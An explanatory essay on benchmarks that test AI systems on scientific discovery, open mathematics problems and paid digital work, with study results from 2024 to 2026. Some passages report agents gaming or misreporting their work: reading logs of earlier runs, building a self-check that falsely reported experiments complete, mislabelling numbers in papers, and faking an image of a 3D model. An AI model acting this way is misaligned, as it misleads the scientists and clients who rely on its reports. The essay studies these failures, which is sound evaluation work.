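The projects in ASI-Bench come from existing scientific sources, so a system may already have some information about the answers. Researchers can prevent this by inventing the laws of the world they test it in. The system then has to experiment, because no textbook describes those laws.

A small pilot study from December 2024, *Numberwang*, is a convenient example because the whole task fits on a page. The model sees three lists of numbers that obey a hidden rule:

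- 3, 3, 6, 9, 9, 18
- 7, 7, 14, 21
- 4, 4, 8

The AI system has up to 19 rounds, and in each one it can propose five more lists and learn which of them obey the rule. Suppose it first guesses that every number is a multiple of the first one. All three lists fit, so it tries 5, 5, 15, which also fits the guess. It learns that this list breaks the rule, so the guess was wrong.

Next the model guesses that each number is the sum of the two before it, except that a number may appear twice in a row. The real rule is nearly the same but allows a number to repeat any number of times, and the model can discover this only by trying a list that its guess rules out, such as 5, 5, 5.

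Most models did not consistently try to disprove their own ideas, although their instructions told them to. When the evidence contradicted an idea, some added exceptions instead of giving it up. Claude 3.6 Sonnet found four of the 10 rules, OpenAI's o1-preview found three, and the other nine models found one or none. The smaller models also often failed because they gave their answers in the wrong format, which is hardly a failure of scientific reasoning. All these models are now about two years old.

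DiscoveryWorld is closer to real research. It simulates a space colony where an agent plays a scientist, and it contains 120 tasks on eight topics, with details that change from one run to the next. In one task the agent has to find the cause of an outbreak of illness, and in another the mathematical relationship that governs a quantum reactor. The agent often needs hundreds of actions to form a hypothesis, gather measurements and test it. It receives separate marks for solving the task, following a scientific process and understanding what it found, so a lucky guess doesn't earn full marks.

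Scientists with advanced degrees solve about 70% of the harder tasks in a benchmark developed by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), while some of the best AI systems complete only about 20%, according to Ai2's *Evaluating agents for scientific discovery*. Ai2 published these figures in April 2026, but the AI systems were about a year old by then, so the 20% figure probably understates what current systems can do. On ScienceWorld, an easier benchmark with school experiments, the best models went from less than 10% in 2022 to just over 80% by early 2025. The 2022 models had earned top marks on multiple-choice questions about the same school science, so those questions measured something quite different from the ability to run an experiment.

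ARIA, a British government research agency, tested newer models in five simulated worlds based loosely on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. Each world has about five laws that differ completely from those on Earth. In each, an AI system called Albert has three to six instruments and up to 24 hours to discover the laws. Several copies of the same model split the work, with one proposing hypotheses, another picking the most useful one to test and a third carrying out the experiment.

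Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, report that GPT-5.5 found all five chemical laws and all but one of the causal laws, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two chemical laws but all the causal ones. In each of ecology, physics and genetics, neither model found more than three of the five laws. Scores had risen considerably over the previous six months. These results are hard to explain by memory and undermine the claim that language models can only repeat variations of rules they have read.

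The scoring is generous, however. The published figure uses the best of three attempts in each world, and systems lose no points for reporting false laws. A system that reports three real laws and two false ones gets the same score as one that reports only the three real ones. In scientific research, the false laws would mislead everyone who relied on the work. Rowstron and Chadha plan to add penalties for false claims.

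Answers can also leak when the worlds are invented. In early runs, some agents found the logs of previous attempts and tried to read them. Rowstron and Chadha now isolate each run and keep the laws secret so that they don't end up in training data. Secrecy helps prevent leaks, but it also makes the results harder to trust because outsiders can't check whether the worlds were well designed. Rowstron and Chadha also worry that if models helped to generate the worlds, the laws might be easy for models to guess.

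The designers of an invented world also decide which quantities exist and which instruments can measure them. They include everything an agent needs and usually little else.

### Discoveries withheld from the system

Real discoveries don't have this artificial neatness, but they appear in every modern system's training data. One solution is to train a system only on text from before the discovery. Hawkins's test does this for Bitcoin, and other researchers have proposed using much older discoveries.

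Yin (2024), in *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist*, lists seven:

1. Work out Kepler's laws, and that the planets orbit the sun, from positions in the night sky.
2. Find the law of inertia and the effect of gravity by moving objects in the video game Minecraft.
3. Find the equation that describes a vibrating string.
4. Find Maxwell's equations of electricity and magnetism in a simulator.
5. Invent an accurate numerical method for solving a common type of equation.
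6. Invent Huffman coding, which stores text compactly by giving common letters shorter codes.
7. Invent a fast way to sort a list.

Yin argues that nobody could remove every trace of such discoveries from a general collection of text, because facts like the earth going round the sun turn up in novels, jokes and school reports. He therefore forbids training on human writing and allows only the data for each problem and some mathematical software. In the string problem, the system has to invent the idea of a rate of change, because knowing calculus would make the rest too easy. He leaves out chemistry, biology and geology because they require physical experiments or too much background knowledge.

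The rule prevents most leaks but excludes every current language model, since all of them learn from human writing. It also makes the task different from Kepler's, since he had read Copernicus. A narrow system that searches for short formulas could pass, and sorting and coding problems suit such searches especially well.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed training a language model only on human knowledge up to about 1911 and testing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A correct derivation would be strong evidence that the model can create new theories. The test would be fair for the last steps toward general relativity but not for the whole path, because by 1911 physicists had special relativity, mathematicians had the geometry Einstein later used, and Einstein had predicted that gravity bends light.

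A failure would be hard to interpret. There is much less text from before 1911 than a modern model learns from, so the system might fail just because it is weaker than today's models. Researchers could check this by testing the system on problems that people of the time could already solve.

Information can leak into such a test in several ways:

- **The text.** A scanned book may have a modern preface, and a digital archive may give a later edition the date of the first. Abram notes a similar problem with recent papers, whose results may appear in lecture slides, online discussions or transcripts of talks before and after publication.
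- **The tools.** An agent with web access can look the answer up. Even the astronomy software that Yin suggests, AstroPy, offers coordinate systems with "heliocentric" in their names, which is a broad hint to a system that is supposed to discover that the planets orbit the sun.
- **The question.** Asking a system to reconcile gravity with special relativity already tells it where the discovery lies. In 1911 most physicists weren't working on that problem.
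- **The examiners.** Researchers who know the answer may rewrite the instructions after each failed attempt and stop when the system succeeds. Each rewrite can pass on a little of what they know.

Good records can expose the last two, but it is hard to prove that a huge collection of old text contains no later material. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the test with a different discovery after a suspicious success.

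### Is the system or the test at fault?

A system may score low on any of these benchmarks because it lacks the ability or because good work was marked as bad.

Records of what a system did are one way to tell whether the system or the answer key caused a failure. Koch had a model examine each BixBench3 run for signs of trouble. The weakest runs were about twice as likely as the average run to stop early or keep repeating a failed step. Of the 65 best runs, only one stopped early and none kept repeating a failed step. A better answer key would not have helped an agent that gave up halfway, so these failures belong to the systems. The same applies to the models that never tried to disprove their own guesses about lists of numbers.

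Song and colleagues found that four leading models from different companies gave the same wrong answer to four of 22 questions about making metal-organic frameworks, a type of porous material. They attribute this to similar training data, which is plausible because the companies train on much the same scientific literature. The answer key is also worth checking when several strong systems agree on an answer it marks wrong. A panel of experts approved these questions, which makes an error in the key less likely but does not rule it out, since experts also wrote the FrontierMath problems.

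More realistic tasks generally have less reliable answer keys. *K-Bench* (2026) uses real requests that scientists sent to AI agents, but it lacks a clean set of reference answers. *SciWorkBench* (2026) required reference answers, independent expert checks and trial runs, and kept only 98 of 647 proposed tasks. Zhou and colleagues spent over 31,000 hours reducing more than 1,300 ideas to 60 projects, or about 500 hours per project.

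Such selection removes bad tasks, but it also removes kinds of research that are hard to grade, such as deciding whether a puzzling result is worth another month of work. A system that scored 100% on the remaining tasks might still be poor at such research. For the same reason, a system that did badly on them might be more useful to a scientist than its score suggests, if she could check its work and point out its mistakes.

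## How do AI systems do on research problems nobody has solved?

A prospective test, whose answer nobody knows when it begins, guards against leaks but leaves the examiners without an answer key. Experts can judge the work instead, but they are slow and expensive. For a project called First Proof, mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved but never published, so the answers couldn't have leaked. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that 30 referees read 39 proofs from four AI systems. For seven of the ten problems, at least one proof passed. The refereeing produced scores on only ten problems, and the organisers would have to repeat it for every new system.

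An unsolved problem may have no solution. Adamczewski and Bloom describe another collection of 50 open problems, which ask for an object with certain properties, such as a graph or a polynomial. Its makers estimate that no such object exists for 10% to 40% of the problems. In experimental science, examiners may also have to wait years to learn, for example, whether a drug helps patients.

### Follow-up papers for working scientists

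Unsolved research problems have no answer key, so Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists what a good answer would require. The scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, took 15 of their own papers, proposed a next step for each that nobody had published, and listed the conditions a follow-up paper would have to meet.

The research directions come from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and all of them need only a computer. In one, the agent has to find out how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its results become useless. In another, it has to find out whether the human eye's three kinds of colour-sensitive cell explain why large differences in colour look smaller than they should. About half of the directions have no score to maximise, so the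 agent has to work out which experiment would answer the question.

Claude Opus 5 drafted the task descriptions and conditions, and the scientists made 112 edits. One task was to find a better way of choosing where to take the next measurement. The draft called for an improvement on the "vast majority" of five test cases. In the final version, the best outcome is a method that matches the accuracy of two older ones on at least four of the five cases, using at most half as many measurements.

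Nine agents attempted every direction. They received the original paper with its code and data, the full list of conditions and internet access, with no time limit. If an agent stopped before judging its work complete, the researchers restarted it, up to five times. An AI judge checked whether each agent's paper was honest about what the agent had done (integrity), whether the agent had handed in everything required (completeness) and whether the work met the scientist's conditions (sufficiency).

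None of the 135 papers passed all three checks, and 114 failed on integrity. The table shows how many of each agent's 15 papers passed each check.

| Agent | Integrity | Completeness | All the scientist's conditions | At least 90% of those conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
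| Each of the other five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros partly reflect strict marking, because a paper fails a check if it misses a single item. For example, 128 papers lacked a required file or record, such as a dated plan written before the experiments. There is also no human baseline, so nobody knows how often a working scientist would satisfy every item. But the agents knew all the conditions beforehand, and 83 papers missed the scientific targets themselves.

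Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs to see what had gone wrong. In 58 of them, the agent accepted weak checks of its own work. For instance, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched them. It then built its completion checker from that program's incomplete list, so the checker reported that all 41 experiments were done.

In 34 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and reported the shortfall instead of trying something else. GPT-5.6 Sol found that its new method did worse than the old one on all three extra materials it had to cover, then wrote the paper. Reporting a negative result is good practice, and some research ideas fail, but the agent gave up even though it had no deadline.

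### Can an AI judge be trusted?

GPT-6 Astra graded all 135 papers four times, including its own, and a paper got credit for an item only if it satisfied that item in at least three of the four gradings. To check these grades, Lee and colleagues showed scientists three anonymous AI-written papers on the scientists' own research directions. GPT-6 Astra agreed with all 41 of the scientists' verdicts on whether a paper had met its goal. But these verdicts were all criticisms, so a judge that failed every paper would have agreed with them too. The comparison doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra would recognise a success.

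Agreement was lower on broader questions. The judge agreed with the scientists on about 80% of the major weaknesses its checklist covered, and on about 69% of the covered criticisms of scientific quality and impact. One scientist complained that the papers "do not tell a story", which is hard to turn into a checklist item.

A different judge also gives different totals. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had Claude Opus 5.5 re-mark 30 of the papers in a different harness. It passed 12 on integrity, compared with six for the official judge. Both judges found OpenAI's agents the most reliable, so that result is probably not due to a judge favouring its own company's models. The count of 114 failures is much less certain, since a more lenient judge would have reported fewer.

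Lee and colleagues describe the 114 papers as "not honest", but a check by Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggests that the agents mislabeled numbers more often than they made them up. The check traced 256 numbers from 18 papers back to the agents' files and found 53 reported results without proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to something else, and only six appeared nowhere. For example, one paper said a method increased the number of quantum operations by a factor of 1.57, but the matching number in the files was the 1.57 seconds that a step of a program had taken.

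Most of these errors therefore look like bad record-keeping, although anyone relying on the 1.57 would be just as misled. The two people who labelled the numbers were on the research team, but they worked independently and agreed on 94% of the claims they both labelled. The errors also help explain why exam scores are a poor guide to research ability, since an exam question never requires a system to remember which of its own forty experiments produced a number.

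### Open problems in mathematics

Answers to mathematics problems largely don't need a judge, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. The examiners still have to make sure that the Lean version of a problem means the same as the original.

FrontierMath Erdős uses Lean to test AI systems on problems posed or made popular by the mathematician Paul Erdős, who left more than a thousand of them. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a website listing the problems, selected the 68 he thought most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open in August 2026. He did this because many of the Erdős problems AI had already solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. A system gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can consult an offline library of mathematics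 papers that stops at 2022.

An AI system could cheat even a proof checker, for example by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true. To guard against this, the checker compares every definition in the problem with a trusted copy and reruns the whole proof in a separate environment.

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the benchmark's 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Astra disproved one conjecture by finding a counterexample, in 15 hours for $218, and proved the other in 16 hours for $247. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, which raised its total to five. Its official score of 3% excludes those extra attempts.

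The score probably understates the systems' mathematical ability, because they have to write out in Lean many results that a human author could simply cite. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The ordinary proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof relied on.

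Even so, Bloom calls AI's best results on famous Erdős problems a watershed. Noga Alon, a mathematician who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, says these models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done" (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

A prospective test stops being prospective once someone solves its problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October 2026, after about three months, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release. The latest model Epoch AI had tested by then had training data ending in June 2026, so none of the scores so far can reflect leaked solutions. Epoch AI can compare later models only on problems that were still open when their training data ended, and that set will keep shrinking.

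### OpenAI's mathematical claims

OpenAI's October 2026 release, which solved so many of Bloom's problems, contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, October 2026). OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Epoch AI now lists those Erdős problems as solved, and anyone can run the Lean proofs through a checker. Specialists have to read the remaining manuscripts, and refereeing hundreds of research papers takes a long time.

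OpenAI used the same model for its best-known claim, made in September, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Greek news site Dnews reports that the effort took 88 hours and cost millions of dollars. It describes the equations as solved but also calls OpenAI's attempt controversial. Specialists need to check a claim about such a famous problem before it counts as evidence.

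Epoch AI's 3% measures how a model does on a fixed list of problems at $300 a run, while OpenAI's October manuscripts show what a company can produce when it chooses the problems and the budget. The manuscripts are more impressive as mathematics, but readers can't calculate a success rate from them without knowing how many attempts failed.

### Papers that faced human reviewers

AI companies have also submitted machine-written papers to human reviewers. For the test it reported in *Nature*, Sakana AI entered three papers in anonymous review at a workshop of the 2025 ICLR conference, a smaller event alongside the main conference (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it under a prior agreement. Most of the human-written papers also passed, so one success in three is unremarkable,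 although three papers are too few to estimate a rate.

Reviewers' decisions also depend partly on luck. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. Kirgis and colleagues add that generating a paper is cheap, so a developer can submit many and announce only the ones that are accepted.

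The researchers therefore turned to better-informed judges, the people who wrote two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but were not yet public. They gave an AI agent each paper's central question and had the paper's writers review the agent's work. Strictly speaking, this is a retrospective test, because the writers already had an answer, but the agent couldn't look it up. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and access to hardware for its experiments.

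The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those in the original papers, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They asked AI reviewers for feedback dozens of times and never received a recommendation to accept, but they added caveats instead of changing course. Both agents used less than half of their model budget and stopped with hours left.

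Two papers are a small sample, and authors who have spent months on a question may prefer their own approach. They also knew that an AI system had written the papers. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, nearly all of the same faults appeared. Lee and colleagues found similar behaviour in fields such as physics and chemistry, which makes the choice of topics a less likely explanation for the faults. Neither model that Kirgis and colleagues tested is still among the strongest, and Astra did considerably better than both in the national-laboratory study.

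### Help, search and unreported failures

Adamczewski and Bloom cite a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao listed reasons to be cautious about AI's successes in mathematics. He said that people leave out the failures and rarely report the full cost, and that outsiders can't tell how much human mathematicians helped.

Epoch AI's extra attempts show how misleading the cost of a success can be. The cheapest successful attempts at Astra's five problems cost about $1,600 in total, while all the attempts, including the failures, cost over $220,000. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find ten results it announced in August would cost roughly $2,000. That estimate would be a poor guide to the cost of solving the next problem if OpenAI counted only the attempts that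 worked.

The extra attempts also provide some evidence on whether Astra succeeds by sheer search. If success were mostly a matter of trying often enough, more attempts should have solved more problems, but 172 further attempts at the unsolved problems produced no solutions. Of the five problems Astra solved, it solved two on every attempt (six out of six and four out of four) and the other three on only some attempts. Luck therefore played some part, but within these budgets Astra could solve some problems reliably and others not at all. A much larger search might still solve some of the others.

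It can be hard to tell how much an AI system's result depended on human help. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). The New York Times then reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, the problem was unsolved in the published literature, but Claude had the group's findings to work from.

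How much this reduces Claude's credit depends on what the group shared. If they gave it only raw measurements, Claude did most of the thinking, but a nearly finished explanation would have left it little to do. A complete record of the conversations, like the one King recommends, could show what they shared. The case also reveals a gap in prospective testing, because users can give a system an unpublished answer.

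Someone also has to choose the problem, which can be the hardest part of research. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, thinks a scientist's role can now shrink to setting the goal, prompting the system and supervising it. But setting the goal may include noticing that a question has become answerable. The agents in the studies by Lee and by Kirgis failed even though people supplied the direction.

For the Scientific Challenge Atlas, researchers from Argonne National Laboratory, the University of Michigan and OpenAI had hundreds of AI agents search for scientific problems that looked important and solvable with existing data, Dnews reports. To estimate how hard each problem was, they had AI systems reproduce published results and measured the effort this took. The first four problems are all in physics. One calculation, part of an effort to reconcile quantum mechanics with gravity, involves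 more than three million integrals, and physicists have worked on it for over 16 years.

The Atlas could lead to valuable science, and its makers hope for solutions within six to twelve months. But it favours problems that seem within reach of AI, which weakens it as a test of general ability. A system could solve all four without showing that it could handle a problem nobody had selected for it. Bloom's list is better in this respect because he set no upper limit on difficulty.

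### One discovery, judged by King's criteria

King's criteria for judging a machine's discovery are correctness, novelty, autonomy, generality, efficiency and reproducibility. Astra's disproof of Erdős problem 74 is a good case to apply them to, because Epoch AI published the failures and costs as well as the successes.

| Criterion | Evidence on problem 74 |
|---|---|
| Correctness | The Lean checker accepted the disproof. |
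| Novelty | Nobody had published a solution before, but specialists still have to judge whether the ideas are new. |
| Autonomy | Astra had no human guidance during the attempt. Bloom chose the problem, and the Lean statement was supplied. |
| Generality | Astra solved one other problem out of 68 under the same rules, and all of them are mathematics. |
| Efficiency | Each solution cost between $47 and $271. There is no comparable figure for human effort. |
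| Reproducibility | Astra solved the problem in all six attempts. |

Astra does very well on correctness and reproducibility, and its autonomy is much clearer than Claude's in the enzyme case. The evidence on novelty is incomplete. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small, overlooked change to an existing method may solve even a famous problem, and experts can take a long time to tell whether that has happened.

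Generality is the weakest point. Astra did not meet all the conditions on any of 15 projects in the national-laboratory study, and that record is a better guide to its breadth than the difficulty of problem 74.

### Why mathematics and experimental science give different results

Astra can solve open mathematical problems but can't finish a follow-up paper to a scientist's satisfaction. The two scores can't be compared directly because the tasks and budgets were different, but a plausible explanation for the difference is who checks the work.

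An agent working on an Erdős problem can check its proofs in Lean throughout. Lean rejects any proof with a gap, and the agent can keep trying until it succeeds or runs out of money. An agent writing a follow-up paper has to decide for itself whether a comparison is fair and whether its experiments are complete. The agents in the study by Lee and colleagues made these judgments badly, even though their projects ran entirely on computers. In a laboratory, an agent would have even less help, because no program can certify that an experiment was sound.

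Mathematics therefore gives the more trustworthy result, but partly because the checker does some of a researcher's job. This also helps specialised systems. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an agent built to search for formal proofs, which went through 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems and their variants and settled nine. Unlike Bloom's, those problems were not picked for difficulty. Still, a system that only wrote proofs could score on a list of open mathematical problems but couldn't begin most of the 15 projects from the national laboratories, so the projects are a better test of breadth, despite their imperfect marking.

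## Can paid work serve as the test?

In 2005 the Stanford computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which would use all the jobs that people do for money to test for human-level AI. The Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* quotes his argument that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things people can do, including their jobs. Researchers could measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines do acceptably.

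Nilsson's lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), compare the Turing test with his employment test and give a sample of jobs from an American list of more than 1,500, including paralegal, proofreader, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. Most of these jobs involve more than conversation, and pretending to be bad at arithmetic, which can help a machine pass the Turing test, would not help it do any of them. Nilsson expected colleagues to call the employment test far too difficult. He replied that passing it is what human-level AI means, because "humans do all of those things".

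He later made the test slightly easier to apply. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013), he decided that machines need only be capable of doing the jobs, whether or not employers use them. Jobs also disappear for reasons other than automation, as buggy-whip making did.

MIRI also points out that no single person could pass the vocational exams for a long list of jobs, although many unusually skilled people might if they had a lifetime to train for each job. A system could therefore fail at many of the jobs and still be generally intelligent.

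A high fraction of jobs done by machines could also mislead, because a separate special-purpose machine might do each job. Driving is paid work, but Google's early self-driving cars relied on highly detailed maps of almost every road, made beforehand. A 1960s researcher might well have taken a self-driving car as a sign of AGI. Nilsson himself wanted "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any job (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2011, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*). The fraction of jobs is good evidence of generality only if one system does them all without engineers rebuilding it for each.

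### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two benchmarks from October 2025 apply something close to Nilsson's idea to work done on a computer. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. In each sector, the team chose the mainly digital occupations that pay the most in total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work, and supplied a finished product for comparison. In one task, an account manager prepares a price quotation for medical equipment. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

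Other professionals from the same occupation compared the results without being told which came from a person. Each comparison took over an hour. The graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of cases. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), as Florian Brand and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI report in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026).

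If two equally good professionals competed without ties, each would win about half the time. A score of 74% therefore means that graders preferred the model's work to the professional's more often than not, rather than that the model is three-quarters of the way to human ability. Graders may sometimes have guessed which work was the model's, though, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

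The Remote Labor Index uses jobs that clients had already paid for. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, bought most of its 240 projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each project includes the original instructions, the files the freelancer needed and the finished work. One project was to make a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds. The projects took freelancers 29 hours on average, but half took less than 11.5 hours.

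Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system at launch succeeded on six of 240 projects (2.5%). Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. By 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%, as the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen reported in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Opus 5.5 and Astra differ by a single project, but Fable 5.2's lead is too large to be luck in the choice of projects.

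### Why the scores differ so much

In October 2025, a reader could have concluded from GDPval that AI was close to matching professionals, and from the Remote Labor Index that it could do almost none of their work. Brand and Burnham compared the two tests with a third, Mercor's APEX-Agents.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of work | Mostly research and writing | Banking, consulting and law | Mostly design, video, audio and 3D models |
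| Source of tasks | Written by professionals | Written by professionals, then made harder for models | Mostly completed freelance jobs |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Judge | Human experts | AI system with a rubric | Human evaluators |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Task length can't explain the whole pattern, since the APEX-Agents tasks are the shortest and the best score on them was well below the best score on GDPval. APEX-Agents revised its tasks to make them hard for models and filled the folders with irrelevant documents for the agent to sort through, while the other two tests supply only what the agent needs.

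Results depend heavily on the type of work. Current systems are much better with text than with pictures, and the freelance projects rely heavily on visual work. This is partly because evaluators had to inspect the results in a web browser, which led Mazeika and colleagues to leave out work such as back-end programming. They also excluded work that requires talking to the client. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that require people to communicate with each other or use a company's own software. Neither benchmark is a random sample of paid work, or even of computer work.

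Agents also had more help in the July round of the Remote Labor Index than in the first. In the first round, they had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. In July, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise their drafts. Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore comes from this extra help. The models still clearly improved, because in the July round Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8, which scored 8.3%, although Fable 5 had a budget three times as large.

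Scoring rules can widen the gap further. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 professional tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of tasks but scored 77.4% overall, presumably with partial credit. An agent that does most of a job well would look useful by its overall score but unreliable by its pass rate. A client who pays for a finished floor plan would care more about the pass rate.

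Human judges are also hard to replace. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched the human verdicts on four earlier systems. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model of a bathroom, which was actually crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program to notice this.

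### How long a task can an AI system do?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the time a task takes a person as its scale. It has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

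where t is the time the task takes a skilled person, h is the system's time horizon and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. A horizon of two hours means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The system itself may need only ten minutes.

In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

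Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most employers, so METR also reports the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time. If the 50% horizon is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is three hours when k is 1, but only 45 minutes when k is 0.5. Two systems with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a great deal in reliability. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the 80% horizon was doubling about every 4.2 months.

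METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least" 16 hours. The horizon is the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, and estimating it requires enough tasks that the system fails. The best systems now fail few of METR's tasks, so their estimates depend more on the assumed relationship between task length and success rate, and on a handful of long tasks. METR had already corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

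The method also assumes that work that takes people longer is harder for machines. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the freelance projects did not fall as human time rose. In the formula, k would be about zero or slightly negative, so the horizon would have no useful meaning. A skilled person can quickly transcribe some music that current systems can't, while a system can finish some digital artwork in minutes that would take a person hours. METR's trend is good evidence of fast progress on software tasks, but it can't show how long a job AI can do in general.

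### When the test itself is wrong

SWE-bench Verified, another popular software benchmark, has 500 problems taken from real faults in open-source programs. A system must change the code, and automated tests check whether the fault is gone. This looks like an ideal work test because the problems are genuine and no judge is needed.

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified but gave up on it in February 2026, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Epoch AI has rated the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page since September 2026.

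The two defects make each other worse. A faulty test may accept the original programmer's solution and reject other good ones, which favors a model that remembers the original over one that works out its own. At the top of the scale, a higher score can then reflect better memory.

### Does more code mean more software?

Developers use these systems every day, so researchers can check whether higher scores lead to more work done. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. MIT Sloan described their study in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

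Besides writing code, developers have to decide what to build, check that it works and fix what breaks after release. If AI speeds up only the coding, these other steps limit the output. Downloads also depend on whether anyone wants the program, so their failure to rise doesn't show that the new code is bad.

SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang, who studied 2.26 million freelance contracts on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7%. A freelancer's education, job history and ratings also became less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful.

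The 7% fall isn't directly comparable with the 41.3% score on the Remote Labor Index, because the contract data end in March 2026, when the best score was about 4%, and the exposed categories cover a different mix of work from the index. By November 2026, demand was growing in some areas. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects, though both companies have a commercial interest in that conclusion. Together, the studies suggest that clients changed what they bought as well as how much.

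### Companies that measure themselves

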